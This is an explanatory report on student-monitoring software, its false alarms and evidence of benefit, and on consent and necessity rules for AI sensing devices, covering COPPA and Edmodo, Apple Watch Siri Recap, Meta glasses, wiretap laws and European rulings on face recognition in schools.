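Some alerts led to hospitalization or arrest. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under a state mental health law. That is about one in seven, but the rate is a poor measure of accuracy because some hospitalized students may not have been in danger and others who needed help may not have been hospitalized. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief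 executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had misused the system, which is meant to catch problems before they reach the police.

Alerts also create new records that can leak. School officials responding to a request from reporters accidentally gave them links to screenshots that had no password protection. In some of the documents, students wrote about suicide attempts. Gaggle has since changed the system so that after 72 hours only people logged into a Gaggle account can open the screenshots, according to Newsday. A false alarm can harm a student's privacy even if the school takes no action, because it puts private writing in a file for other people to read.

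### The case that monitoring saves lives

Schools have serious reasons to try monitoring. Suicide is the second leading cause of death among Americans aged 10 to 24, according to GoGuardian's product sheet, and some students reveal their distress only online. Lawrence officials said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even a false alarm can help. A school counselor quoted in the Associated Press investigation said alerts gave her a chance to meet students she might not otherwise have known.

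GoGuardian (2025) makes the strongest claims, estimating in a press release that its Beacon software had prevented 18,623 students from coming to physical harm since March 2020. It also cited the Neosho School District in Missouri, which once had youth suicide rates 30 times the national average and then reported no suicide deaths in four years. But a student's safety after an alert does not show what would have happened without it. A few deaths can also sharply raise a single district's suicide rate, so some decline from such a high rate would be likely even without new software.

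*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers better evidence. It compared youth suicide rates in 65 American counties with sustained Beacon use to those in 1,236 other counties from 2018 to 2022, using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed over time. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

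This large difference does not establish that Beacon had an effect, and the researchers warned that causal inferences were limited. Counties that kept using Beacon may also have hired more counselors or adopted other prevention programs. AJMC (2026) describes the same difficulty in research on the national 988 crisis hotline, because states where more people used the hotline may also have had other mental health initiatives. County figures also include young people whom Beacon did not monitor and cannot show whether an alert preceded any particular rescue.

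*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a study from the research organization RAND first published in 2023, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed school staff, parents, advocates and others. The researchers considered the tools potentially useful, according to K-12 Dive, but their interviewees raised concerns about privacy, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy. Interviews can show how schools use alerts, but they cannot measure how many deaths the alerts prevent. Boudreaux also told the Associated Press that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in schools without enough counselors, The Independent reported.

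Better data could settle much of this. Districts that plan to adopt monitoring could start at randomly chosen times, so researchers could compare schools that have it with schools still waiting. Because suicide deaths are rare, the trial would need many districts and should also count hospital visits for self-harm. Vendors would have to supply records of every alert, the response to it and what later happened to the student. Researchers would also need to know about students who came to harm without any alert, since a system can look accurate if nobody counts the cases it missed.

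Such research is feasible. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, whose free monitoring tools covered more than five million children, to study which online activity came before suicide-related behavior.

A trial could also test whether schools need monitoring at all hours. When it launched Beacon, GoGuardian (2019) reported that 80% of the at-risk notifications that required action came during school hours, so monitoring only during those hours would have caught most of them. But the remaining 20% might include some of the most urgent, because a student in crisis at midnight may have nobody around to notice.

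### What students stop writing

Monitoring could also make students less willing to write honestly or ask for help. Students told the American Civil Liberties Union that surveillance had affected their friendships, their dealings with school staff, their online activity and the clubs they considered joining. Hurkadli and Stewart also cite research suggesting that students may not fully express themselves when they know someone is monitoring them.

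This evidence comes mainly from students' own accounts and does not show how many distressed students stay silent. But self-censorship could make monitoring less effective as well as unpleasant. If students move their most private conversations to personal phones, the software will miss those conversations while continuing to flag homework. Alerts from school accounts might then fall even if students were no safer.

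Some students have more reason than others to be careful when they are monitored. According to Creel and Dixit, Gaggle flagged words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in Minneapolis as possible signs of bullying, and at least one student was outed to their parents as a result. Research cited by O'Daffer and colleagues found that most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring for risks of harm, while students' views were mixed.

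### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the danger it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 pupils, 20 of whom are in danger, and its software detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 pupils correctly and about 100 wrongly. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of any product.

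The software would correctly flag 18 pupils and miss two. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,980, or about 100. Only 18 of the 118 alerts, roughly 15%, would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18%.

The result depends heavily on what the software is meant to detect. According to GoGuardian's product sheet, nearly one in five teenagers has seriously considered suicide. If the target were everyone in that much larger group, almost every alert would be correct at the same error rates, but staff would have nearly 1,900 pupils to follow up. Human review can also improve the figures. The table assumes a reviewer removes nine in ten false alarms without discarding any real ones.

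| Assumed case, 10,000 pupils | Pupils in the target group | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in real danger | 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Pupils in real danger, with human review | 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Pupils who have considered suicide | 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

Human reviewers must read the private writing of about 100 pupils who were never in danger, and they cannot identify the two pupils the software missed.

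The press figures are hard to compare with this example. Lawrence officials thought more than a third of their alerts raised a real issue, a higher share than 15%, but Gaggle looks for many things besides imminent danger. At the rate of the district where alerts named about 10% of students, 1,000 of 10,000 pupils would be flagged. If only 20 of the 10,000 were in real danger, at most 2% of those flagged could be among them. Monitoring may still be worthwhile when few alerts are correct, depending on the response. Reaching 18 pupils in danger may justify a hundred unnecessary conversations with a kind counselor, but a hundred unnecessary police visits would be much harder to justify.

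### Agents that flag events in a user's day

A sensing agent may make far more judgments about one person than school software does. Suppose an agent checks for signs of an emergency 200 times a day, with the same assumed error rates, and its user has one emergency a year. It would make 73,000 checks a year and raise about 730 false alarms, or two a day. Roughly one alert in 800 would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 80,000 checks.

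This calculation does not apply to everything an agent might flag. Doorbells and appointments are common, so alerts about them can be right most of the time. Mistakes also tend to repeat, so an agent that learned from corrections could stop making some of them, such as a false alarm triggered each night by a user who watches crime dramas. Modern language models can use more context than a search for single words, so the 1% error rate may be too pessimistic. Checking this would require public data on real-world use.

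The school comparison is also weaker when only the user sees the alert. An adult who gets a mistaken warning can dismiss it immediately, whereas N. M. had to persuade a principal. The comparison is much stronger if the agent sends the alert to a parent, an employer or the police, who may lack the context to interpret it and may have power over the person it concerns.

Bystanders are worse off than users here. If an agent mistakes a colleague's joke for a threat, the colleague cannot correct the mistake and may not know the agent has flagged anything.

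It would make sense for agents to show alerts only to the user by default, and to ask before sending them to anyone else. An emergency when the user cannot respond is a reasonable exception, since a fall detector cannot get permission from an unconscious person. Before a vendor lets an agent send other kinds of alerts automatically, the vendor should publish how many of those alerts were correct in real use, how many real events the agent missed, and what happened to the people the agent wrongly flagged.

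## Who can consent for the people recorded

Consent is valid when a person knows what will happen to their data, agrees to that particular use and can refuse without serious consequences. They should also be able to change their mind. Clicking "I agree" below long terms of service may meet none of these conditions.

One person can sometimes consent for another, as parents do for young children, but they need authority over the decision and a duty to act in the other's interest. American schools consent to data collection for their pupils on roughly this basis. The user of a sensing agent has no such authority over a colleague or a stranger, and usually has their own reasons for wanting the recording.

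### School authorization

School authorization under COPPA lets a school consent in the parents' place, so a teacher who wants 30 young pupils to use a website tomorrow doesn't have to wait for 30 families to reply. According to the FTC, the company must first tell the school what data it collects and how it uses and discloses that data, and the school can authorize only educational uses. For commercial uses such as advertising, the company must ask the parents directly.

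Letting a school consent in place of parents is reasonable if the school understands the product and can turn it down. A district with a lawyer and a technology office may judge a vendor better than most parents could. A teacher who signs up for a free app alone is in a much weaker position, and many classrooms on the Edmodo platform depended on such teachers.

### The Edmodo case

Edmodo, a California company, ran virtual classrooms where teachers could host discussions, share materials, give quizzes and message students and parents. Any teacher could open a free account, and districts could buy a paid version. Students registered with their name and email address, and Edmodo sometimes asked for their date of birth and phone number. According to the FTC's business guidance on the case, it also collected their school, location, profile picture, cookies and IP addresses. Edmodo used persistent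 identifiers, which can be used to recognize the same device over time, to show advertisements on the free version.

Children as young as kindergartners had Edmodo accounts, and the company estimated that about 600,000 students under 13 used the platform in 2020. Edmodo kept personal information indefinitely until at least 2020, then adopted a two-year limit.

Edmodo's terms of service made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. Teachers were supposed to get written consent from the parents of every child under 13, send them the privacy policy and keep the forms on file. The terms offered a sample permission slip, but the link to it was missing. All this appeared at the bottom of the second page of a document that teachers did not have to open before signing up.

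A teacher could in principle have authorized the collection or asked the parents, but Edmodo did not supply the information needed for either. Even a fully informed teacher had no authority to agree to advertising, because it is a commercial use.

The Department of Justice sued Edmodo on the FTC's behalf in 2023. The complaint alleged that Edmodo broke the COPPA Rule by collecting children's data without proper notice or valid consent and by keeping it too long. It also alleged that Edmodo violated the FTC Act, the general consumer protection statute, by unfairly passing its own legal duty on to schools while giving them confusing and inaccurate instructions. A practice is unfair under that act if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the injury. This was the FTC's first unfairness claim about a company's dealings with schools.

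Edmodo settled, and the order prohibits it from requiring children to disclose more information than an activity reasonably needs, using their data for advertising or profiles, or using schools as intermediaries to get parents' consent. Edmodo may still rely on school authorization, but only after meeting several conditions, including agreeing to use the data solely for education. It must follow a retention schedule that explains why it needs each kind of data and sets a deletion date no more than a year away, and it must delete models built with data it collected from children without valid consent.

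The order suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not pay. The company had already closed its American service around September 2022, so the order served mainly as a warning to other vendors. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the unfairness claim.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

In 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorization to the COPPA Rule, with definitions of a school and an educational purpose. The FTC (2025) left these provisions out of its final amendments because the Department of Education was planning changes to the FERPA regulations and the FTC did not want the two to conflict. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. School authorization affects a great many children, but it still rests on guidance, which an agency can revise more easily than a rule.

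The amendments now require operators to get separate verifiable consent from a parent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can let a child use an app without agreeing to share the child's data with advertisers. Most companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply.

The same separation would be useful for sensing agents, because a single yes or no cannot express some preferences. For example, someone may not mind appearing in a friend's private notes but may object if the friend's device sends those notes to another company.

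### The Siri Recap café test

Teachers using Edmodo at least knew which children they were signing up, whereas someone wearing an Apple Watch may know nothing about the people at the next table. *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes a trial for the technology site 404 Media in which Cox wore a Series 12 watch with test software over the Thanksgiving weekend and set Siri Recap to listen all day.

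On the Monday, Cox chatted in a café with a barista who did not know the watch was listening. About ten minutes later a summary appeared, which mentioned that the barista had bought a video game at a discount. Cox then sat in a corner typing while the barista talked with other customers. The watch summarized those conversations too, including holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details.

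At home, the watch captured Cox's partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room. The partner said the summary of the session was inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the test, *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). Cox found errors in other summaries too.

Cox was one reporter trying unfinished software, and deliberately chose the setting that captures the most. Apple's safeguards, such as deleting the audio and leaving out speaker labels, also have value. Apple says the watch notifies the wearer whenever scheduled listening starts or stops, and Siri Recap pauses if the wearer turns on noise cancellation in their AirPods. Live Rewind's chime sounds even when the watch is on silent, to alert people nearby, but Cox found that people in conversation sometimes did not hear it.

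Most of these measures limit the harm after the watch has heard someone, but don't let that person refuse. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal. Apple says the software prioritizes conversations that include the wearer, but this does not exclude other conversations. When Cox asked about the strangers in the café, Apple replied that the feature is optimized for whatever conversation is most audible to the wearer. The café summaries may therefore not have been a malfunction, since a barista talking across a quiet room could easily be the most audible person there.

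In *Watch what you say*, Whittaker (2026) notes that Apple has not explained how other people can opt out. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Whittaker that technology companies increasingly present privacy as a personal responsibility, but that it depends just as much on social contracts.

### Meta's glasses and the indicator light

Meta's camera glasses signal to bystanders only some of the time. A white light on the front blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video for their gallery. Meta (2026) says the light has no off switch and the camera stops working if someone covers the light. In July 2026 the company announced an update that also disables the camera if someone has physically tampered with or destroyed the light. Meta considers it impractical to use a sound loud enough for people at a distance to hear.

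On newer models of Meta's glasses, the recording light stays off when the AI assistant uses the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) gives two reasons. The first is that someone who asks the glasses to translate a menu wants help and does not intend to save or share a picture, so bystanders have less at stake. The second is that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI interaction, and might then miss it when someone was filming them. Meta says it instead protects bystanders through steps such as removing key identifying information. On its 2023 glasses, the light still turns on whenever the camera is used because of how the hardware works.

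The worry that people will ignore the light is plausible, but it supports a different signal for AI use, such as a steady light in another color, at least as well as it supports no signal. The argument from the wearer's intent is weaker. According to Meta's instructions, when a wearer asks about their surroundings, the glasses send a photo to the company's cloud, and the wearer can look at it later in an app. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that contractors may sometimes review media shared with Meta AI after software has filtered it. Other people could therefore see a picture of a diner at the next table even though the light never came on.

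In the same week as the tampering update, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing prototype glasses with a "super sensing" feature. The glasses would record audio continuously and take a picture every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask what they had seen or heard. An AI model would analyze this material and upload its analysis to Meta's servers as text, according to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*. Meta would not store the images and audio after processing, and the wearer could not access them.

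Meta planned at the time to leave the light off, reasoning that no human would see the images, but it was still debating this internally and had not made a final decision. The company declined to comment on prototypes, but said its glasses "need to be loved" by wearers and the people around them. The product may also not be ready soon. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly testing prototype AI specs that record everything* (2026) questions whether the battery could support all-day recording.

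The plan has the same weakness as Apple's claim that no recording exists. The text on Meta's servers would be a derived record, and the wearer could search it for what a bystander said or did. The Information earlier reported that Meta was exploring face recognition, which could remind the wearer of someone's name. Combined with super sensing, it would let the wearer look up everything the glasses had captured about that person.

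Even the existing light may not give people much notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people do not know what it means or cannot see it well in daylight. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that a German privacy agency called it "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said in EPIC's *Daily Beast* (2023) that it would be shocking if a bystander noticed such a small signal, let alone understood it, because people see lights and hear pings from devices all the time.

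### One-party and all-party recording laws

American recording laws grew largely out of statutes against wiretapping and hidden microphones. Under one-party consent, the federal standard, a person in a conversation may record it or allow someone else to. Under all-party consent, everyone in the conversation must agree. California requires all-party consent, and Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*, notes that many other states have similar rules. The rules can differ between phone calls and in-person conversations.

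One-party consent covers only conversations that the consenting person takes part in. The table shows how both rules would apply to what the watch captured in Cox's test, assuming the law would treat each conversation as private and the watch's processing as recording.

| Conversation | Under a one-party law | Under an all-party law |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer and the barista | The wearer's consent is enough | The barista must also agree |
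| The barista and another customer | One of those two must agree | Both must agree |
| The partner and the therapist | One of those two must agree | Both must agree |

The wearer's consent is enough in only one of the six cases. This assumes that the conversations are private and the recording is deliberate, and both assumptions are open to dispute. A conversation across a café counter may not count as private, since the speakers can expect others to overhear it, whereas a therapy session at home almost certainly does. Wiretap statutes generally cover deliberate interception, and someone who leaves a watch listening all day may not have meant to capture any particular conversation.

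Apple's position that the watch makes no recording may help it more here than under FERPA, but probably not enough. California's law covers eavesdropping with a device as well as recording. Federal law defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication through a device, and the definition does not require anyone to save the audio. In *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio*, written on the day of the announcement, Weinstein (2026) thought the feature looked problematic in many states. In *New Apple Watch features may require new legal precedent for privacy*, Lovejoy (2026) expects the courts will have to decide.

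Courts are already applying these old statutes to chatbots, call-center software and transcription tools, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green and Megan Archibald Co-Author Article in New York Law Journal*. In *AI Notetakers*, the law firm McLane Middleton advises other lawyers that a tool that records a meeting must comply with the wiretap law of every participant's state. A call between people in five states effectively has to meet the strictest of the five laws.

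In December 2026 the New Hampshire Department of Justice told Cox that its Data Privacy Unit was reviewing Apple's features and had been in contact with the company. The Illinois attorney general's office encouraged affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described the features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

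According to Recording Law, a legal reference website, New Hampshire makes it a crime to record a conversation with only one party's consent, though a lesser crime than recording without anyone's consent. Anyone whose conversation is unlawfully intercepted can sue for at least $1,000.

Under these laws, the person who makes the recording bears most of the legal risk. Apple tells users to follow the relevant laws while selling them a feature that can listen all day. In *New Apple Watches have ears* (Leancrew, 2026), the blogger Dr. Drang calls it unfair for a watch owner to have to defend a transcription made "with Apple's encouragement", and suggests that Apple indemnify its customers.

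Edmodo similarly designed the data collection and left legal compliance to teachers, even though COPPA had placed that duty on Edmodo. But no federal statute clearly requires the maker of a watch to get consent from adult bystanders. The FTC's power over unfair practices is broader than COPPA and could in theory reach such a company. A bystander who gets no signal cannot reasonably avoid the recording, but it might be hard to show that a summary of café gossip caused substantial injury.

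### Whether the wearer's consent is enough

The law is unsettled, so it helps to consider the underlying argument that only the wearer needs to agree. It goes roughly like this:

1. People may listen to what others say within earshot and remember it.
2. They may write it down afterward without asking.
3. A sensing agent's summary is a note of this kind.
4. The wearer has agreed to let the agent make it.
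5. So nobody else needs to agree.

People usually listen and take notes without asking permission. They keep diaries about their friends, for example, and only special relationships, such as a doctor's with a patient or a lawyer's with a client, impose much stricter duties. Requiring everyone's consent would also hurt some of the people with the strongest reasons to record. A deaf guest who uses captions to follow a dinner conversation should not need permission from everyone at the table, and someone documenting a violent partner's threats can hardly ask for the partner's consent.

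The comparison between a summary and a handwritten note is much less convincing. People can write down only what they noticed, but Cox's watch summarized things Cox had not noticed. People also adjust what they say according to who seems to be listening. A barista who sees a customer typing will reasonably assume that the customer isn't listening. Em, a privacy activist whom Whittaker interviewed, accepted that anyone can take notes on every conversation but said the technology "normalizes it happening at all time and in every context".

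A wearer's consent covers only the wearer. A customer wearing the device has no authority to consent for the barista who serves them. Even a school, which has some authority over its pupils, could not consent on their behalf to Edmodo's advertising.

The wearer's consent alone is a reasonable ethical basis for some limited uses. Suppose the wearer takes part in an everyday conversation, and the agent makes a short summary that only the wearer can read and that soon expires. This is close to a diary entry, and asking permission every time would be excessive, although an all-party consent law may still require the other speakers' consent. The wearer's consent is a poor basis for capturing strangers' conversations or anything people say in confidence.

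### A barista, a child, a classmate and a patient

A barista cannot easily walk away from a customer whose watch is recording, or refuse to serve everyone who wears a watch. One exchange about coffee carries little risk, but a barista might serve dozens of wearers a day, and the summaries made by several regulars' agents could together describe much of the barista's life. Asking for consent with every order would be absurd. Having the agent ignore conversations that do not include the wearer would be more practical. The café's owner could also set a rule for the premises, but the owner's permission to record would not count as the barista's consent.

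At home, a parent has the authority to decide for a young child, but American courts have limited this authority in recording cases. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a parent could consent to the taping of a child's telephone calls if the parent reasonably and in good faith believed it was necessary and in the child's best interest. A parent who wears a sensing agent for convenience would struggle to meet that test. As both guardian and user, the parent is supposed to protect the child's interest but also benefits from the recording.

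If a toddler appears in an agent's summary of breakfast, it is unlikely to matter much. A 15-year-old who confides in a parent has a stronger claim to be asked, and the teenager may be less likely to confide again if the agent stores the conversation. If a child's friend comes to play, the wearer has no authority over the friend and would need to ask the friend's parents or turn the agent off.

School authorization covers a vendor that the school has chosen, after notice, for an educational purpose. A student's own watch or glasses meet none of these conditions, so the authorization would not cover their recordings of classmates. The school can still make rules for its classrooms, such as allowing live captions for a deaf student but prohibiting stored summaries of what other pupils say. At a college, most classmates are adults who can consent for themselves. A professor may let students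 record the lecture, but that permission does not extend to what other students say in the discussion afterward.

At a medical appointment, consent depends largely on who wears the device. Patients have good reason to record, since medical instructions are easy to forget, and they can ask the doctor for permission. If the doctor wears the agent, the patient may be afraid to refuse someone whose help they need. The doctor should ask separately from other paperwork and make clear that treatment does not depend on the answer. McLane Middleton counts New Hampshire and twenty other states with privacy laws that require consent before collecting sensitive information, including health information. These laws mostly apply to businesses, so they may restrict a clinic more than a patient's relative.

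In Cox's test, the watch recorded a therapy session because its wearer was close enough for it to pick up the conversation. The patient was not wearing the watch and, as far as anyone reported, neither was the therapist. They could not have given informed consent to a recording they did not know about, and the wearer's convenience is a weak reason to override the confidentiality of therapy. This is the clearest case for requiring agreement from the people in the conversation.

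### Signals, places, opt-outs and excluded voices

Asking everyone is often impractical, so designers and lawmakers have looked for substitutes. The simplest is a signal, such as a light or sound. It gives people notice, not a chance to consent in advance, but they can then object or stop talking. A signal works best when it is easy to recognize and comes before capture begins. Live Rewind plays its chime after the speech it retrieves. A continuous light on all-day glasses would at least show that they were sensing, although a passenger on a crowded train might be unable to move away.

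Rules for particular places let someone who knows the setting decide what may be recorded. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes a gym that uses signs to prohibit live streaming and to ask members who film their exercises to keep others out of view. Clinics, changing rooms and counseling offices could have stricter rules. Siri Recap can already follow a schedule based on location, so a vendor could build in automatic pauses there.

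Restricting recording by location has limits. Gym staff can see someone holding up a phone, but a watch summarizing a conversation looks much like one showing the time. Many therapy sessions also take place by video at home, where a location setting cannot distinguish therapy from other activities. Broad bans need exceptions for disabled people who depend on recording or captions, a need New Hampshire's legislators overlooked when they banned classroom video.

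Opting out works reasonably well when people know about the device and can identify its user. Apple's notice for its internal meeting tool lets outside participants object before a meeting. In public, Meta relies on etiquette, telling wearers of its smart glasses to stop recording if anyone objects. This helps only people who notice the glasses and are willing to confront a stranger. It is also unclear how the advice would apply to AI features that work with the glasses' light off.

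An automatic opt-out could reach more people, but the device would need to recognize those who had objected. If it recognized them by voice or face, they would have to provide biometric data to protect their other data. The 2025 COPPA amendments count biometric identifiers that can recognize an individual as personal information, so a registry of children's voices would also need parental consent. A phone could instead broadcast an anonymous "do not record" signal to nearby devices. This would avoid collecting biometric data, but it would protect only people who carry a phone, and different companies' devices would have to honor the signal.

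The agent could also learn to recognize the wearer's voice and discard everyone else's. This protects strangers without asking anything of them. However, the wearer would have only half of each conversation, and live captions would be useless to a deaf wearer. The wearer's half may also reveal the other person's secret, as in "I'm so sorry to hear about your diagnosis".

A compromise is to keep other people's voices only while the wearer is taking part in the conversation. The software could hold audio in a buffer until the wearer spoke, and discard it if the wearer stayed silent. This approach would make mistakes when conversations overlapped, and it would need an exception for lectures, which the wearer could turn on by hand. But it would probably have left out most of what the strangers said in Cox's café, and perhaps the therapy session too.

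This should be the default for any agent that stores summaries, because it requires no effort from people who do not know the device is there. Live captions that disappear within seconds could include everyone. The wearer should still have to ask permission in confidential settings. A vendor that says its agent favors the wearer's own conversations should publish how often the agent captures other people's.

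## When sensing is forbidden or must be shown necessary

Recording may be unnecessary even if everyone has agreed to it. Sensing is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve its purpose well enough. It is proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion. Suppose a school wants to know which pupils are in class. If a teacher can call out their names, facial recognition cameras are unnecessary, however well they work. Even if only cameras would work, they might be disproportionate, because a slightly better attendance register may not be worth a database of children's faces.

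Under the GDPR, consent can be a legal basis for using someone's data, but an organization must still collect no more than its purpose requires. European regulators and judges have applied both rules to schools where families had signed consent forms or were going to.

### Face recognition for attendance in Skellefteå

A high school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested face recognition for taking attendance on 22 pupils for three weeks. A camera filmed them as they entered the classroom, and software compared the images with photographs registered in advance. According to Datainspektionen's *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), the Swedish data protection authority's decision on the case, the pupils' guardians had explicitly agreed, and pupils could choose the usual attendance check instead. The data stayed on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked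 cabinet.

The municipality's school board said that attendance took 10 minutes per lesson and that the cameras would save 17,280 hours a year. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North* gives that same figure as the total time the school's teachers spent on attendance. The board's estimate therefore seems to assume that the new system would take no staff time.

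The authority fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), its first fine under the GDPR (IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine*, 2019). It held that the families' consent was not freely given, because pupils depend on the school for their grades, student aid and future prospects. It accepted that families might be able to consent to a school photograph, but attendance checks differ because schools are legally required to make them and the results matter a great deal to the pupil. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine and the reasoning on consent in June 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

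Valid consent would probably not have made the trial lawful. The authority separately found that scanning faces was disproportionate because the school could check attendance in less intrusive ways. It considered the intrusion serious despite the small number of pupils and the short duration, and noted that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects. Keeping the data offline did not help either, because on-device processing does not affect whether the school needed to scan faces.

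The authority said little about how well the alternatives worked. The board had argued that manual registers contained errors, and Forrester reports that the school also tried radio tags, which many pupils forgot to bring. Under the GDPR, an alternative need only be satisfactory, not equally good, and a register with a few mistakes may well be. But the decision would be more convincing if the authority had compared the error rates.

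The same authority later allowed a school to film during the day to prevent fires, as described in EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires*. It still fined the school 800,000 kronor, partly because the cameras ran around the clock and covered larger areas than necessary. A necessity test can therefore limit when and where a device senses without forbidding sensing altogether.

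### School gates in France

In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of facial recognition gates with Cisco at two high schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. The system would identify pupils at the gates and track people's movements, including those of occasional visitors it could not identify. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, opposed the plan in October 2019, and the trial never ran. The CNIL said the system was neither necessary nor proportionate for making entry smoother and safer, according to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019).

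The region had not withdrawn its decision to launch the trial, however, and civil liberties groups and a parents' federation challenged it. In *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020), the Tribunal administratif de Marseille annulled the decision. The region had planned to obtain consent through a signed form, but the judges held that a signature was not a sufficient safeguard because pupils were under the authority of the people asking for it. They also ruled that the region had no power to start the trial, because supervising pupils was the responsibility of the schools' principals.

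The court expected the region to prove that simpler methods than face scanning would fail, and noted that the region had not shown that badges, with video cameras if needed, would be inadequate. The CNIL took the same approach in its November 2019 guidance on face recognition trials. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the need for highly reliable identification had to be established, and there had to be no suitable, less intrusive method.

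If the same burden of proof applied to sensing agents, a vendor that wanted its glasses to listen all day would have to explain why a button or wake phrase wasn't enough.

### School canteens in Britain

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been more willing to accept consent. In September 2021 nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began using face recognition to charge 2,569 pupils for lunch. Staff photographed each pupil at the till, and software matched the photo to a stored template to open the pupil's account. The council paused the system within seven weeks, after complaints and press coverage, and then deleted the templates.

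The council claimed that 97% of parents had consented, according to Privacy International's *ICO warns North Ayrshire Council for adopting facial recognition in schools*. In the ICO's letter to the council, *North Ayrshire Council's use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools*, the regulator accepted that consent was the right legal basis but thought the council had probably not obtained it properly. An email to families said that face recognition "will be used" for all secondary pupils who wanted school meals, and the council never explained how the alternative would work. The council also asked parents to decide for 11- to 14-year-olds, although Scottish law presumes that children can consent for themselves from age 12.

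The ICO's later guidance, *Case study*, requires schools to offer a genuine alternative, such as a swipe card, a PIN or cash. Pupils who choose it must not wait longer or pay more. These requirements are a practical way to make consent freer, and the Swedish trial might have come close to meeting them.

The guidance is less clear about necessity. It says schools must show that face recognition is necessary and proportionate, but also that it is unlikely to be necessary for providing lunch. The second statement concerns schools that rely on their public duties instead of consent, but it is hard to see how a school could meet the first requirement when pupils can also pay with a swipe card. Privacy International reports that critics were disappointed that the ICO had not questioned the technology itself, and their criticism is reasonable. The guidance has been under review since a new data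 law passed in June 2025.

In March 2023 Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils, replaced fingerprint payments with face recognition. Until November it assumed that pupils consented unless their parents had opted them out. The ICO's *Data Protection Act 2018 and UK General Data Protection Regulation Reprimand* (2024) criticizes the school for failing to assess the risks beforehand and says that consent requires an affirmative act. It also recommends that the school consider whether cashless catering is necessary and proportionate, though this recommendation is not legally binding.

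Penalties in these cases had little to do with the number of children affected. A three-week trial on 22 pupils led to a fine, while systems used on many more pupils led to a letter and a reprimand.

### New York's ban

From December 2020, New York law prohibited schools from using any biometric technology, including fingerprint readers, with narrow exceptions such as identifying employees who had consented (Moreira and Fallon, *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination*, 2023). The education commissioner could not authorize such technology until the state had produced a report on it.

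On September 27, 2023, after that report, Commissioner Betty Rosa banned face recognition and let local districts decide whether to use fingerprinting and other biometrics. The order covers public, private and charter schools and any product that can perform face recognition, according to StateScoop's *New York bans facial recognition tech in schools*. Since the order prohibits both buying and using the technology, a school could not use it even with signed permission slips.

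The New York State Education Department's order (2023) cites research suggesting that face recognition may produce more false matches for people of color, women and children, among others. It also cites the lack of evidence that the technology had detected and helped prevent violence in real life. By contrast, it describes the concerns about fingerprinting as minimal.

Rosa's decision amounts to a proportionality test for a whole state, since it weighs the risks against the evidence of benefit, so a district does not have to repeat the test each time a vendor offers it a camera.

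### The EU ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has been in force since February 2, 2025, and predates Apple's listening watches. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the compliance guide *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

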